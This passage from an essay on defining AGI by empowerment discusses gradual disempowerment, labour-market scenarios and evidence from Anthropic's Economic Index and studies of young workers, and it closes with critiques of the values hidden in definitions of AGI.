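Her uplift is 3 in both cases, but her bargaining power has doubled in one and fallen by about two thirds in the other, because there the employer has a good substitute for her. An empowerment-based definition of AGI that measures only uplift would treat these cases as identical.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them, even if no AI tries to seize power. Changes in one area can reinforce those in another. For example, a company that earns more with fewer employees can spend more on lobbying for looser rules, which may help it replace more people.

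Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue have little reason to invest in their citizens. They expect companies to first stop hiring juniors and then replace more senior staff. They want wide access to AI that strengthens individuals, along with stronger democratic institutions. They share part of OpenAI's remedy, but think access alone won't be enough.

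Economists have modelled how output could rise while labour loses out. NDTV Profit describes a working paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute, with three scenarios for the US in 2030. In the modest one, AI adds 1.6% to the economy and unemployment barely changes. The other two look very different, and the last two rows of the table below follow from the other figures, if labour's share would otherwise have stayed at 60%:

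| In 2030, compared with no AI | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in office and professional work | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in manual and interpersonal work | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 56.1% instead of 60% | 45.2% instead of 60% |
| Total income from labour | +1.3% | −0.3% |
| Total income from capital | +19% | +81% |

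In the extreme scenario, the economy is almost a third larger, but workers as a group earn slightly less and the owners of capital receive all of the gain. Korinek and colleagues stress that the scenarios aren't forecasts. They also surveyed nearly 11,000 American adults. When they put the respondents' expectations into the model, the results were very close to the substantial scenario.

The most hopeful reply to the objection is that when AI makes some work cheap, the work that still needs people can become more valuable. In the same table, pay for manual and interpersonal work rises by a third in the extreme scenario. This helps nurses and builders more than accountants, and lasts only until machines can do that work too. Governments could also redistribute the gains. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the extreme scenario would need transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social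 Security and Medicare together, and note that transfers on this scale "have no precedent". People could vote for such transfers, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes may count for less once governments no longer depend on the voters' work.

### Do people delegate to AI or work with it?

Whether people mostly hand tasks over to AI or work on them with it is an early sign of how much AI can do without them. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into five types. Two count as automation, where the user either gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", or asks for a task and then for changes, such as making an email more casual. The other three count as augmentation, where the user develops a piece of work with Claude, has Claude check their own work, or uses Claude to learn.

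Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more than people who chat with it. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of these business uses were automation, compared with about half of uses on its website. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly on the website, and automation had fallen sharply among business uses. Some of that fall may come from programming, a growing part of business use, because Claude Code splits the work into small steps that the Index classifies separately.

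The latest edition, from June 2026, gives no overall split but shows that the product affects how much people delegate. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided by itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its other products. Two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of task. To produce a blog post, the median user of the chat products went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the median Claude Code user wrote one prompt. People were still heavily involved in tasks from higher-wage occupations, where Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

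Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their use of Claude. Those who delegated the most work to it were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and four other aspects of work. More than half of all respondents said that AI had made their skills more valuable. But the link between delegation and optimism may exist because people who like AI delegate more. The sample was also far from typical, since 12% were women and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics. Early-career workers gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do, and were the most worried about losing their jobs.

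These categories describe conversations, so they are only a rough guide to power. When a tenant tells Claude to write a letter to the landlord, the conversation counts as automation, but the tenant has gained power. When an employee works out with Claude how to do her job, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if her employer then uses the result to manage without her.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

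Junior employees do much of the routine work that AI handles best, so they are the people most likely to lose bargaining power early. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The first version of the study, from 2025, estimated the gap at 13% using payroll records covering millions of American workers. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work, while young people's employment held up where people mainly used it to augment their work.

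Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in US tax rules made software development more expensive. All three would have hurt young programmers at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab, found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole, and the mix of occupations had begun to change before ChatGPT's release.

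Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company, which accounts for any shock that affects all its staff equally. They found a similar pattern after leaving out technology companies. Interest rates could still have made companies cut junior posts in particular, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Small effects on the whole labour market can coexist with large effects on a small group, as the title of the 2026 paper suggests.

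Evidence from inside companies fits the idea that AI reduces hiring more than it causes dismissals. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has been filling a smaller share of junior technical positions. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says the share fell from 27% to 9%. By August, AI agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. Hiring managers increasingly looked for judgement and autonomy rather than technical knowledge. Anthropic is an unusual company, and neither study has a comparison group of companies without AI.

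The same research shows why experienced staff still have bargaining power. Agents at Anthropic spent around 80% of their sessions waiting for a person to respond. Even employees outside technical roles would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Human attention is scarce there, which makes people who can direct agents well more valuable. But junior employees have traditionally learned the judgement this takes by doing routine work. A measure of uplift would also leave out the people companies no longer hire, since it records only what AI does for those who use it.

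### Whose values does a definition contain?

Every definition of AGI includes a judgement about what matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) explains this using the philosophical term "thick concept", which means a concept that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy", for example, describes a body and implies that its condition is good, and "intelligent" works the same way. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which gives other work less importance. Morris and colleagues also make a judgement about what counts when they leave physical tasks out of their levels of AGI.

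Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart don't regard these values as a flaw, but they object to authors who present their choices as purely technical, and to companies making such choices for everyone. They argue that if large corporations alone decide what AGI is for, the decision rests on power and lacks legitimacy. An engineer might answer that people of any politics need a common measure to compare systems. The three reply that a common measure also favours some people over others, since the best standard for assessing risk may not be the best one for tracking progress.

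Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to give up AGI as the field's main goal. They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead, and letting users, experts from other fields and the people AI affects help choose them. They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the problems, but think the term attracts too much hype. If the field insists on one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

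Defining AGI by what it lets one person do sounds close to defining it by empowerment. Such a definition shows more clearly than its rivals that people's own purposes matter, including unpaid ones, whereas the OpenAI Charter focuses on paid work. It also seems to avoid imposing a goal on anyone, because each person chooses what to do with the AI.

Defining AGI by what it lets each person do can still hide value judgements in the word "each". Suppose AI doubles what people can do on average. Everyone might be able to do twice as much, or one person in ten might be able to do eleven times as much while the other nine gain nothing (0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2). Someone has to choose whether to measure the average, the median or the worst-off person, and that choice is political. A measure of individual gains also leaves out goals that people can reach only together, such as clean air or a fair tax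 system. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart criticise treating intelligence as a property of separate individuals, and defining AGI by individual empowerment has a similar focus.

Anyone who defines AGI by empowerment should state whose gains count, how to combine them, how to treat losses to other people, and who can change or withdraw the AI. These details would make the values behind the definition clearer than those behind a list of cognitive tests. If they are left out, the word "empowerment", which almost everybody likes, hides the most disputed values. Measuring empowerment in bits does not settle these choices.

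The added detail has the same drawback as a deployment-based definition, because an unchanged model could stop being AGI if its supplier tripled its prices. Researchers could avoid that by keeping a definition based on the machine's capabilities and setting separate goals for who should gain from it. They would also avoid a problem with company announcements, since a company that defined AGI by what people gain and then declared that it had built AGI would also be claiming to have made people better off, by a measure it chose itself.
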